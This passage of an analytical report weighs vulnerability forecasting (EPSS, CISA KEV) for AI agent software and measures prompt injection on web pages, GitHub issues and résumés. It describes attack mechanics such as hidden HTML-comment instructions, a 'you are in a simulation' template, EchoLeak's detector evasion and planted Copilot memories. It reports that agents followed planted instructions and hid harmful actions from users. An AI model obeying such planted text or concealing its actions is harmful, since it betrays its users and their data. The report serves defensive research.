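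The dates for CVE-2025-3248 are from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), and The Hacker News (2026) reported the listing of CVE-2025-34291. FIRST archives its daily scores, so a researcher could look up each flaw's EPSS score on the day the flaw came out and on the day before CISA listed it, but nobody has published both scores for the other three. One good result for n8n is therefore little evidence about agent software in general, especially as Martinuz and Ceravolo chose it as an illustration.

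### LiteLLM and Starlette: reaching the tools without the model

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and LiteLLM can act as the go-between. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that an outsider could exploit CVE-2026-59822 to get a logged-in MCP session by sending LiteLLM an invented access token. The attacker might then be able to use whatever tools the owner had set up for the agent.

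Callahan (2026), in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, describes the mistake in the code. When LiteLLM's check of the token failed, the program carried on with an empty identity record, and the later checks didn't stop it. The Starlette flaw, CVE-2026-48710, comes from two parts of the program reading the same request differently. A stray character in the request makes the security check see a harmless address while the server delivers the request to a protected one. (The article is machine-written and its list of CISA's seven additions differs from eSecurity Planet's, so its account of the details deserves some caution.)

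Neither attack involves persuading a model to do anything. An attacker who gets into the gateway can use the tools directly, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would give no protection. Version 1.84.0 of LiteLLM patches the token flaw.

Starlette's flaw has a CVSS score of 6.5. An organisation that patches only flaws rated 7 or higher would have skipped it, even though many AI servers use Starlette. The damage depends on what each server protects, which a severity score for the framework can't reflect.

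### Why EPSS can score these flaws

Most of the flaws in the table look like those that attackers have exploited in other server software for years. The attacker sends a request over the network, often without needing an account, and ends up running code or using someone else's permissions. FireCompass (2026) reviewed the ten flaws that CISA added in the week of 31 August, most of them in products unrelated to AI, and found mainly faults in authentication and access control, with few memory errors. Three flaws that week had a CVSS score of 10, and Kestra's fitted this pattern well enough to have the highest EPSS score of the three.

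EPSS is trained on past flaws, and features such as "remote attackers" and "code execution" mean much the same for Langflow as for a mail server.

Agent software now also produces the other signals that EPSS uses. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that the October release of the Metasploit attack toolkit covers six Langflow flaws, including five critical flaws that let an attacker run code. A Metasploit module was a strong predictor of attacks in the version 3 test, so EPSS scores for these six flaws should rise if they weren't already high.

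The labels also work here, because a request to a web server can match a signature. CrowdSec's report on CVE-2026-33497 shows how such a label is produced. The flaw lets an outsider read files on a Langflow server, including the secret key that signs login tokens. The outsider can then use the key to become an administrator.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | GitHub publishes the advisory |
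| 13 July | The scanning tool Nuclei gets a template for the flaw |
| 3 August | CrowdSec releases a detection rule |
| 19 August | CrowdSec records the first matching request |
| 28 August | Attempts peak at 127 in a day |

CrowdSec says little happened before the Nuclei template came out. But it had no detection rule until three weeks after the template, so its data can't show what happened in spring. The 16 quiet days after the rule went live suggest there was no steady stream of attacks just before the wave in late August. A model trained on these records would learn that attackers took five months to exploit the flaw, which may not be true.

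It is also hard to tell from the records how many attackers there were. CrowdSec counted 275 internet addresses, but nearly two thirds of those it could examine belonged to Amazon's data centres in Dublin, where a single customer can rent many addresses. CrowdSec couldn't confirm that any attempt had succeeded. Neither uncertainty matters for EPSS, which counts a flaw as exploited after one recorded attempt.

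Attackers also keep using old Langflow flaws, as they do with old flaws in other software. Posts collected by Intruder describe a November 2026 attack that used CVE-2025-3248 against a decoy run by VulnCheck, 18 months after CISA had listed the flaw. The attacker was looking for keys to AI services.

The vendor's name may work less well as a feature. CISA lists the vendor as Langflow for CVE-2026-33017 but as IBM, which now publishes the software, for CVE-2026-9198. If the data that EPSS uses changed in the same way, the model would classify the newer flaw as an IBM flaw, and what it had learned about Langflow would no longer apply.

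### Whether prompt injection appears in KEV

A search of 65 KEV entries by title or type of flaw found none that describes prompt injection, but this does not prove that none exists. The 65 include the 11 in the table with a known type, all 32 that CISA added between 28 October and 23 November 2026, all seven from 2 September, and the 20 most recent as of late September 2025, with some overlap between groups. Most of the catalogue is older and concerns products without a language model. The important gap is from October 2025 to July 2026, when CISA added about 300 flaws, of which the search covered only a handful.

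A flaw's title can also leave out the method of attack. On 10 November CISA listed a flaw in Microsoft Outlook under the title "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action". The title doesn't mention an AI assistant, but it would fit one that acted on an email without asking the user. Only the full record or a report of the attack could rule that out.

The closest case is CVE-2026-110193, a flaw in Langflow's built-in assistant that CISA hasn't listed. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, describes it as one of four Langflow flaws that IBM disclosed on 28 October. Someone with an ordinary account can get the assistant to write a component that contains operating-system commands and submit it to the server. Two of the other flaws let an outsider in without an account.

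This flaw has a CVE identifier, a severity score of 8.8 and a fix in version 1.13.0, so it could enter KEV if attackers exploited it. The attacker has an account and interacts with the assistant directly, which makes this different from the kind of attack that worries people who let agents read their email. A KEV entry for the flaw might well be labeled "code injection", in which case a search for "prompt injection" would miss it.

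### What the sample leaves out

The table includes only flaws that somebody has seen attacked, so it can't show how likely the next Langflow flaw is to be attacked. Estimating that for Langflow, LiteLLM, n8n or any other product in the table would require a list of all the product's CVEs, including those that nobody has attacked.

A rough calculation suggests that attackers have used a high share of Langflow's CVEs. They have apparently used at least eight, counting the six in KEV in August and the two reported outside it. If that were only 1% of Langflow's CVEs, about the share of all 2025 CVEs that VulnCheck found exploited by the end of that year, Langflow would have at least 800, which is implausible for one product. But Langflow is popular, easy to reach and holds valuable keys, so its rate may be much higher than that of an agent tool with a few hundred users.

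Detection is uneven as well. Sysdig, CrowdSec and others watch for attacks on Langflow, but an attack on a little-known agent tool may leave no public trace, and the flaw it used will then count as unexploited in the training data. KEV also has gaps. It omitted the second n8n flaw despite VulnCheck's evidence of exploitation. CISA has begun to list flaws in more specialised AI software, such as MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, but these few entries don't make up for the missing records.

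### How Directive 26-04 sets deadlines

A KEV entry gives US federal agencies a deadline for patching the flaw. CISA's June directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), bases the deadline on four criteria: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it gives the attacker. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, and each agency has to answer the first for its own machines. The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to deadlines of 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, though the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. The deadline changes if the answers change, so an agency that takes a Langflow server off the public internet may get more time to patch it.

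The deadlines for fixing agent software show how the new directive differs from the older rules. CISA gave agencies 21 days to fix the first Langflow flaw in 2025, and 14 days for CVE-2026-33017 and the n8n flaw in March 2026. Under the new directive, agencies got three days to fix the August Langflow flaw and, on exposed systems, the Kestra flaw, but 14 days for the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. The deadlines probably differ because the Langflow and Kestra flaws let an attacker take over the whole server, while the other two only let an attacker get past a login.

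Even a three-day deadline can come too late. If the directive had already applied to CVE-2026-33017, the deadline would have been 28 March, ten days after the first recorded attack. Installing the patch doesn't remove an intruder, so for the most urgent flaws agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in.

KEV status concerns attacks that have already happened, and the other three criteria concern what an attack would involve, so none of the four estimates the probability of exploitation. An agency could use EPSS to decide which unlisted flaws to fix ahead of their deadlines, which for the n8n flaw would have meant acting in January instead of March. The directive's criteria also apply to one CVE at a time. CISA classifies the n8n attack as one that can't be automated, which would keep the flaw out of the three-day group, but automation may become possible once an attacker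 combines it with the flaw that bypasses the login.

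## Prompt injection measured in the wild

Prompt injection appears rarely, if at all, in CISA's catalogue, but people do plant instructions for AI models in web pages, GitHub issues and job applications. In 2026, three groups of researchers counted these attempts. It is much harder to observe whether a deployed agent read and obeyed the text, so researchers have mostly tested that by showing the same text to models under controlled conditions.

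### Web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It looked in each page's source, and in the response headers sent with it, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variants of an order to disregard earlier instructions. Tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the 27,860 matches and kept 12,075. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected devices and services, for a total of 15,387.

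Only the Common Crawl data can be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers queried the other two services for pages that already matched. It contains 9,676 pages with an injection, or about 8 per million, on just 285 hosts. The wording is also repetitive. The 15,387 injections reduce to 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the total. The most common template, with 3,504 copies on 373 hosts, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A site owner can add a thousand injections with one change to a page layout, and a forecaster who counted pages would record that change as a thousand attacks.

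Most of the injections don't look like attacks on an agent's user.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Getting AI bots to reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
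| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

One injection can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who wants scrapers to collect random numbers may see it as self-defence. The clearest attacks are the 13 attempts at theft and the 157 disruptive injections that contain commands to do things such as delete files or database tables. Together they make up about 1% of the total. In Common Crawl, site operators wrote 81% of the injections, and visitors wrote 220, or 1.8%, in comments and similar posts.

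Many of these instructions will never reach a model. About half are in response headers, which an agent doesn't receive if its browser passes on only the page's text. Others are in code comments or in text that matches the background colour. Only 236 are visible to a human reader.

A forecast for the next 30 days needs the number of new injections, but most of those in the Common Crawl pages are old. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from three months earlier for 9,236 of the pages, and 8,600 of those copies already contained an injection. The other 640 or so pages gained one during the three months, or roughly 210 a month. This estimate omits pages too new to have an archived copy and injections added and removed before October.

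The researchers tested 100 distinct instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%). Small open models did worst, following it in 8% of trials on pages converted to plain text, a format that lacks the markup showing that a sentence is invisible or part of a comment. Commercial models complied in 5 of 800 trials. Models produced nothing usable in a fifth to a quarter of the trials on pages with full markup, usually because the page was too long, which partly explains the low rates for those pages. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the instructions could affect only the summaries.

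The search would have missed injections in other languages, in images or in unusual wording. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login, and a malicious site could show its injection only to AI agents, hiding it from the crawler. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections that a list of phrases can miss, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

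Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. A language model sorted the keyword matches, and people reviewed what remained. They found pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI answers, notices telling agents to stay away, and helpful requests to add context to a summary. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

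The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts. If the group grew from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance. An increase from 1,000 to 1,320 is unlikely to be chance, although it might still come from one site owner adopting a new page layout.

### GitHub

Software projects on GitHub are a better place to look for attacks. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) or open a pull request (a proposed code change), and the project's AI agents may read it. Those agents sort new issues, review code and run commands, often with access to the project's credentials.

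Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. They first searched one month of data for typical injection phrases, but 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection. So they looked for hidden text instead. GitHub doesn't show maintainers the text inside an HTML comment, but an agent that reads the raw issue receives it.

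After filtering out routine markers, the researchers found hidden text in about 4.9 million items. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI. In 7,890 of those, all the hidden text came from the project's template for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into each one. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281.

Two thirds of the 2,281 were notes from projects to their own agents, for example to stop two agents from working on the same task. Another 374 steered what an AI would write, such as a request to review code in Japanese, and 345 were restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks, or one for every 3.3 million items.

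One account made eleven of the 43 attacks by filing the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, with an instruction for any agent working on the issue to promote the account first. Of the other 32 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nine of those 24 named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had read the project's configuration. Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal credentials, and eight tried to make an agent report a false verdict, for example that an issue had passed its checks.

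The attacks are concentrated, so the average rate understates how often some repositories are hit. Nineteen attacks hit repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, received four between 7 March and 19 August 2026, while the numbers GitHub assigns to new items there rose by about 7,300. That is roughly one attack per 2,000 items, more than a thousand times the average. This rate is somewhat too high because the period starts and ends with an attack.

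The attackers' identities are often unclear. The median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, and six attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour for proving that an exploit ran. Nakibly and Babo count these six as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. A forecaster who excluded security research, as CISA does, might have to drop some of the 43 attacks.

The researchers then replayed all 43 attacks to five current models, each with a suitable role and simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight (19%), one only in part. Four of the eight exposed information or ran an outsider's commands, and the other four applied the attacker's labels to an issue. The other models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, carried out none, though zero out of 43 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 returned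 no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which avoided some attacks but also left its job undone. No model complied once the researchers removed the HTML comments, but a project that removes them from everything its agents read also loses its own hidden notes.

The researchers judged only each model's first response in the replay, and they had to approximate the real agents' instructions. The count is complete for issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026, except for attacks that the filters missed. For comments, the study relies on an archive that had only about 2% of GitHub's new issues in August, so finding no attacks in comments is weak evidence that there were none. The study also excludes visible instructions, which an agent would read as easily as hidden ones.

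### Job applications

Some real job candidates hide text in their résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, the oldest from 2019. The detector looks for text that a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page, then uses a language model to judge whether somebody hid it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

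Over 90% of these contain no instruction. The applicants hid lists of skills, invented experience or text copied from the job advertisement, hoping that software would match the keywords. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection", but people were doing it in 2019, before language models commonly screened applicants, and it also works on a simple keyword search. Counting only planted instructions leaves about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400.

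The true share of résumés with hidden text could be below 1% or well above it. Zhang and colleagues describe the 1% as a lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but the detector also raises false alarms. In a manual check, about 86% of its flags were correct, which would reduce the 2,030 flagged résumés to about 1,750. The reviewers also read 100 résumés that had passed both this detector and a second one, and found no hidden text. With a sample of only 100, up to 3% of the résumés that passed could still contain hidden text, which would be three times as many as the detector flagged.

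The trend is also less clear than the study's summary suggests. In the longer of its two datasets, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers became aware of the practice. The share also fell in the other dataset, but the estimated number of such résumés grew because there were more applications.

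Nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone an interview, because the data don't include hiring decisions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested a screening system on artificial résumés and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the outcome. Filtering out suspicious text still let 16.7% of attacks succeed. Keeping the applicant's text in a separate channel from the system's instructions stopped every attack tested, but might not stop others.

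The rates from the three studies differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Searched | Found | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion web pages | 9,676 pages with an injection | 8 |
| | 127 pages where a visitor had posted one | 0.1 |
| 142.7 million GitHub items | 2,281 with hidden text for an AI | 16 |
| | 43 attacks | 0.3 |
| 196,682 résumés | 2,030 with hidden text | 10,300 |
| | About 140 with a hidden instruction | 700 |

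Nakibly and Babo note that their overall rate is close to that of the open web, which they put at 13 per million. That figure is the number of injections from all three of Khodayari's sources divided by the number of pages from Common Crawl alone. The similarity is probably a coincidence anyway, because most of the GitHub items are projects' notes to their own agents.

### What Check Point's fivefold rise counts

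The summary of Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) states that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. Check Point, a security company, infers that these are indirect prompt injections because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in documents or through agents. In *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a page promoting the report, the company states this inference as fact in the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

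Check Point counted long prompts that its detector flagged as malicious. Some may be documents with planted instructions. Others could come from a user who pasted text to get around a chatbot's rules, or from a security team testing its own system. The number could also rise because customers started sending longer documents to their models, or because Check Point changed its detector. The summary doesn't define "longer" or give the number of prompts.

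Check Point also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which matters a lot when real attacks are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless prompts would produce Check Point's 1% even if there were no attacks. Nakibly and Babo's classifier labelled 1,019 GitHub items as attacks after the check for copied forms, and manual review confirmed 32. Check Point's figure can't be used as a count of attacks on agents, but it is still somewhat useful because it covers prompts sent to AI systems, while the other studies cover public pages and one company's résumés.

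### Incidents with victims

None of these studies identifies a person or company that lost something because an agent followed a planted instruction. Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier cases from outside the laboratory, but they describe such reports as anecdotal and give no measure of harm for either. The cases are prompt injection against Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 and researchers' use of it in 2025 to influence the peer review of their papers.

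Other well-known cases are demonstrations. Researchers have extracted credentials from Anthropic's, Google's and GitHub's coding agents using only pull request titles and issue comments, according to Nakibly and Babo. In EchoLeak, researchers exploited an AI product already in use. These cases show that the attacks can work on real products, but not that a criminal has used them.

At least one real agent obeyed hidden text, though the request was harmless. The software project Fleet asks any agent that fills in its pull request form to identify its tool and model, and the agent did so in the example that Nakibly and Babo examined. Only the targeted agents' logs could show what happened in the 43 attacks. On 10 November, 34 of the attacks were still online with the hidden text intact, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an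 agent that reads old issues could still come across the instruction.

Reports of "AI attacks" can also describe attackers using their own agents as tools. Check Point Research describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attacker saved hacking instructions in a file that his coding agent loaded at the start of each session. The victims' agents played no part, so the case shouldn't be counted as a prompt injection.

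### What determined attackers achieve

Tests give a very different impression of how easy injection is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an agent working on an ordinary task read an email, file or web page that the participant partly controlled. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

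The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with text-based tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

The success rate per attempt is a poor guide to whether an attacker will eventually get through. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, they would have succeeded in about 30. The model's weaknesses were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, and the average rate understates the risk to an agent used in one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in every scenario.

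An attack that works on one model often works on others. The researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded only against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which tells the model it is inside a simulation, worked on nine models and in 21 of the organisers' 41 scenarios with only small changes to the wording.

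Automated attacks face a similar barrier. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had one language model write injections and revise them based on the target's responses. This succeeded 45% of the time against a small open model and about 5% against GPT-5. With four independent attempts, it succeeded against GPT-5 in 30% of cases. Four single attempts at 5% each could reach at most 20%, so the two figures must count success differently. Injections tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker would need to practise on a strong model.

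Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Participants could also see when an attempt failed and revise it. A real attacker usually knows much less. The bound does not cover what attackers could achieve with more effort, since successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition.

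Newer models resist the old attacks better. In a test of up to 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model in the competition, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attackers had no chance to adapt the attacks to the newer model, so the test probably overstates the improvement.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 19% from the GitHub replay either. The competition counts every discarded draft as a failure, whereas Nakibly and Babo replayed only texts that attackers had finished and posted.

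### Why so few attacks turn up

The lack of known victims on GitHub is unsurprising. If every targeted agent had run GPT-5.6 Luna and behaved as it did in the replay, the 43 attacks would have succeeded eight times in about a year, and four of these would only have put wrong labels on issues. With the stronger models, there might have been no successes. It is harder to explain why people make so few attempts when trying takes so few resources.

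Better defences don't directly reduce the number of attempts, because an attempt counts whether or not the model obeys it, but they could discourage attackers who expect to fail. The web data show little sign that people are adapting to defences. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections simply order the model to drop its task, and Zhang and colleagues found no résumé with the machine-optimised text that academic researchers use. The people writing these injections either don't know that stronger methods exist or don't care enough to use them.

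Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created over four months, so unless the filters missed most of the hidden attacks, such attacks were rare there and poor visibility is not the main reason so few were found. Nobody has published a comparable count for email, private documents or company chat. Successful attacks would be especially hard to see in those places, since the competition showed that an agent can take a harmful action and still give its user an innocent-looking answer.

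Job applicants hide instructions in résumés about 2,400 times as often, per document, as GitHub users attack agents, which suggests that motive matters. Applicants have an obvious reason to influence a screening system, can guess that one will read their file, and need only add a line of white text. But a résumé is always meant for a screener, while most GitHub issues may never reach an agent with anything worth stealing, so the comparison doesn't separate motive from opportunity.

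Google favours the explanation that injections weren't worth the effort, because they used to be difficult and the agents they compromised often couldn't carry out the attacker's plan reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Criminals are showing some signs of interest. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools for indirect injection.

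Between June and September 2026, the number of projects that coordinated their own agents through hidden notes in new issues and pull requests rose from 11 to 69. The monthly number of attacks over the same period was 4, 5, 8 and 4, excluding one account that filed eleven copies of the same issue. If a shortage of exposed agents were the main limit on attacks, attacks should have increased as more projects adopted agents. These counts are only weak evidence against that explanation, because they are tiny and most of the projects that leave such notes are too obscure to interest an attacker.

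The attacks on large companies' repositories are consistent with both remaining explanations. Attackers had a motive because those projects hold valuable credentials, and an opportunity because the projects were among the first to let agents read issues from strangers. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally prominent projects with and without such agents. Nakibly and Babo published every attack they found, but the comparison also requires the number of projects whose agents read outsiders' text, which nobody has counted.

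## Why prompt injection does not fit vulnerability records

EPSS takes its cases from the CVE list, so it doesn't require a count of exposed machines. Each entry is one case, and EPSS uses sensor records to determine each month whether attackers tried to exploit it. This works as long as a flaw meets four conditions, and prompt injection has trouble meeting each of them: the flaw is distinct and belongs to certain versions of a product, it disappears when the owner installs a patch, attacks on it leave a recognisable trace, and it gets a public entry early enough to be useful.

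Prompt injection can meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) extend to any behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An agent that sends its user's files to a stranger clearly qualifies. Under the rules, a numbering authority also may not refuse an identifier solely because the product is AI or runs in the cloud. Some prompt injection flaws therefore have CVEs, and EPSS scores them like any others.

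### EchoLeak and its 7% score

The best-known of these is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could get Copilot to leak internal data by sending one email containing planted instructions. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email first evaded Microsoft's injection detector and then got around a filter on links. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE came out on 11 June.

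GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the public record.

| Field | Value for CVE-2025-32711 |
|---|---|
| Affected version | A dash |
| Tag | Exclusively hosted service |
| Weakness type | CWE-74, a general category for injection flaws |
| CVSS score | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NIST's database |
| CISA's assessment, 14 June 2025 | Exploitation: none |
| EPSS score, 16 November 2026 | 0.0717, 94th percentile |

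Taken literally, the EPSS score is a 7.2% chance that at least one data partner would record an attempt to exploit EchoLeak in the 30 days after 16 November 2026. By then the flaw had been closed for about 18 months. A recorded attempt is still possible, because EPSS counts attempts on targets that aren't vulnerable, and anyone could send a copy of the old email. But it is hard to see how a sensor would record it, because the message would arrive as ordinary mail and Copilot would read it inside Microsoft's data centres. A security program on the recipient's computer might recognise an email that used wording from the published research, but probably not one that had been reworded.

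The score more likely reflects features that EchoLeak shares with other flaws. Its record describes a remote attack on a Microsoft product that requires no account, and in version 1 of EPSS, having Microsoft as the vendor alone multiplied the odds of attack by about eleven. None of the feature families in version 3 covers hosted services, and the features of version 5 aren't public. If the current model also doesn't use the tag, it scores EchoLeak much like a Windows flaw that many owners have yet to patch.

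CISA's "none" is consistent with the 7.2% EPSS score because "none" records the evidence CISA had three days after publication, while the score is a forecast made 17 months later.

Microsoft was best placed to see real attacks because it could search its own logs for emails that reached Copilot and data that left. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data. If Microsoft's search was thorough, that rules out theft but not failed attempts, which EPSS would count. A customer could search its own old mail for suspicious messages, but nobody outside Microsoft could do so for all customers.

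For a customer, the forecast also comes too late. EPSS scores only published CVEs, so EchoLeak had no score during the months when the attack worked and got one only after it stopped working. A company that fixes everything above 5% would have to open a ticket for EchoLeak, then find that there is no patch to install. Security Point Break (2026) lists what defenders can do about such flaws: audit logs, review configurations and trust the vendor's fix. Defenders could also limit which outside emails Copilot reads, but that would only help against future injections.

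### One weakness in many products

The next prompt injection may closely resemble EchoLeak. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The CVE Program's counting rules determine whether those cases are one vulnerability or a dozen.

CVE rules give separate identifiers to flaws that vendors can fix independently, and a single identifier to products that share the same vulnerable code. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and they all share one if there is not.

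The number of CVEs assigned for prompt injection in agents depends on whether developers can safely let a model read untrusted text, which is an open research question. If they can, every agent that follows planted instructions has its own flaw. If they can't, as David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspects, a literal reading of the CVE rules would give one CVE to the model and none to the hundreds of agents built on it. Numbering authorities should assign separate CVEs when they are unsure, so in practice each product gets its own.

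*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants text an agent mistakes for trusted details, such as the name of a comment's author. The attack worked on six agents from four suppliers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Suppose attackers use it against one of the six next year. If all six agents share one CVE, the fraction of CVEs exploited is one out of one. If each has its own, the fraction is one out of six. A model trained on the first list would learn a base rate six times as high from the same attack.

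### Models, versions and repeated runs

A CVE record is supposed to identify the affected versions so that owners can check whether they have one. Amazon's entry for CVE-2026-136267 describes a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted coding service, that could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's environment through text that the agent repeats. As reproduced in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the record gives dates, 18 May to 30 October 2026, in place of version numbers. It also limits the flaw to agents running certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, so two subscribers could have used the service on the same day with only one of them exposed.

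Most vulnerability records don't name a model. A vendor can replace the model behind a hosted product without changing the product's version number, and the new model may follow planted instructions more or less often. In the replay of the GitHub attacks, only one of the five models followed any of the planted instructions, so switching models could change a project's risk considerably without any edit to its code. The switch itself would not change the CVE record or the EPSS score.

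Success can also vary with the format of the data. Choi and colleagues' method worked 31% to 43% of the time, depending on the model, when the agent's data was in JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33% to 100% of the time when it was in web pages. EPSS does not use such rates, but they matter for deciding whether a flaw is fixed. Suppose a planted instruction still works in 5% of runs after an update. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no success and might close the case. The tester would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and that result would apply only to the wording, task and model tested.

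Even a complete fix may not remove what an attacker has already planted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a document about Einstein got Microsoft's Copilot to save a malicious rule in its long-term memory. The rule influenced later conversations, and deleting the document wouldn't have removed it. An intruder's programs can also remain on a Langflow server after it is patched, but an administrator can search for them. A planted memory is harder to find because it is stored as a sentence among the user's saved preferences.

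### When the same text is an attack and an instruction

A malformed request that exploits a web server is an attack whoever sends it, apart from researchers and testers with permission, so security software can detect it by matching a signature. Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft's security centre, argue that planted instructions can't be recognised from their text alone. For example, a document might tell the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is just content to summarise if the user has asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Likewise, an email asking for details of a stock market flotation may be an ordinary request from a colleague or an attack by a stranger.

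Context7 supplies programming documentation to coding agents, and its "Custom AI Instructions" feature also passes them instructions. CVE-2026-75130 describes an attacker writing those instructions to make an agent leak passwords or delete files. Traffic monitoring would show instructions arriving through a channel built for them, so detecting the attack would require judging the author's intentions.

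The CVE Program itself has trouble separating vulnerabilities from intended behaviour. CVE-2026-35022 described a way to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run commands set in its configuration. According to Vulners, the numbering authority withdrew the CVE because Anthropic's help text warns people to use the mode in question only in folders they trust. A configuration the user wrote is a setting, but one that came with a stranger's project may be an attack. Even then, the rules allow authorities to treat well-documented behaviour as intended. A related entry, CVE-2026-35021, is still on the list, but NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* marks it "disputed". A forecaster who trains on the list also adopts these decisions about what counts as a vulnerability.

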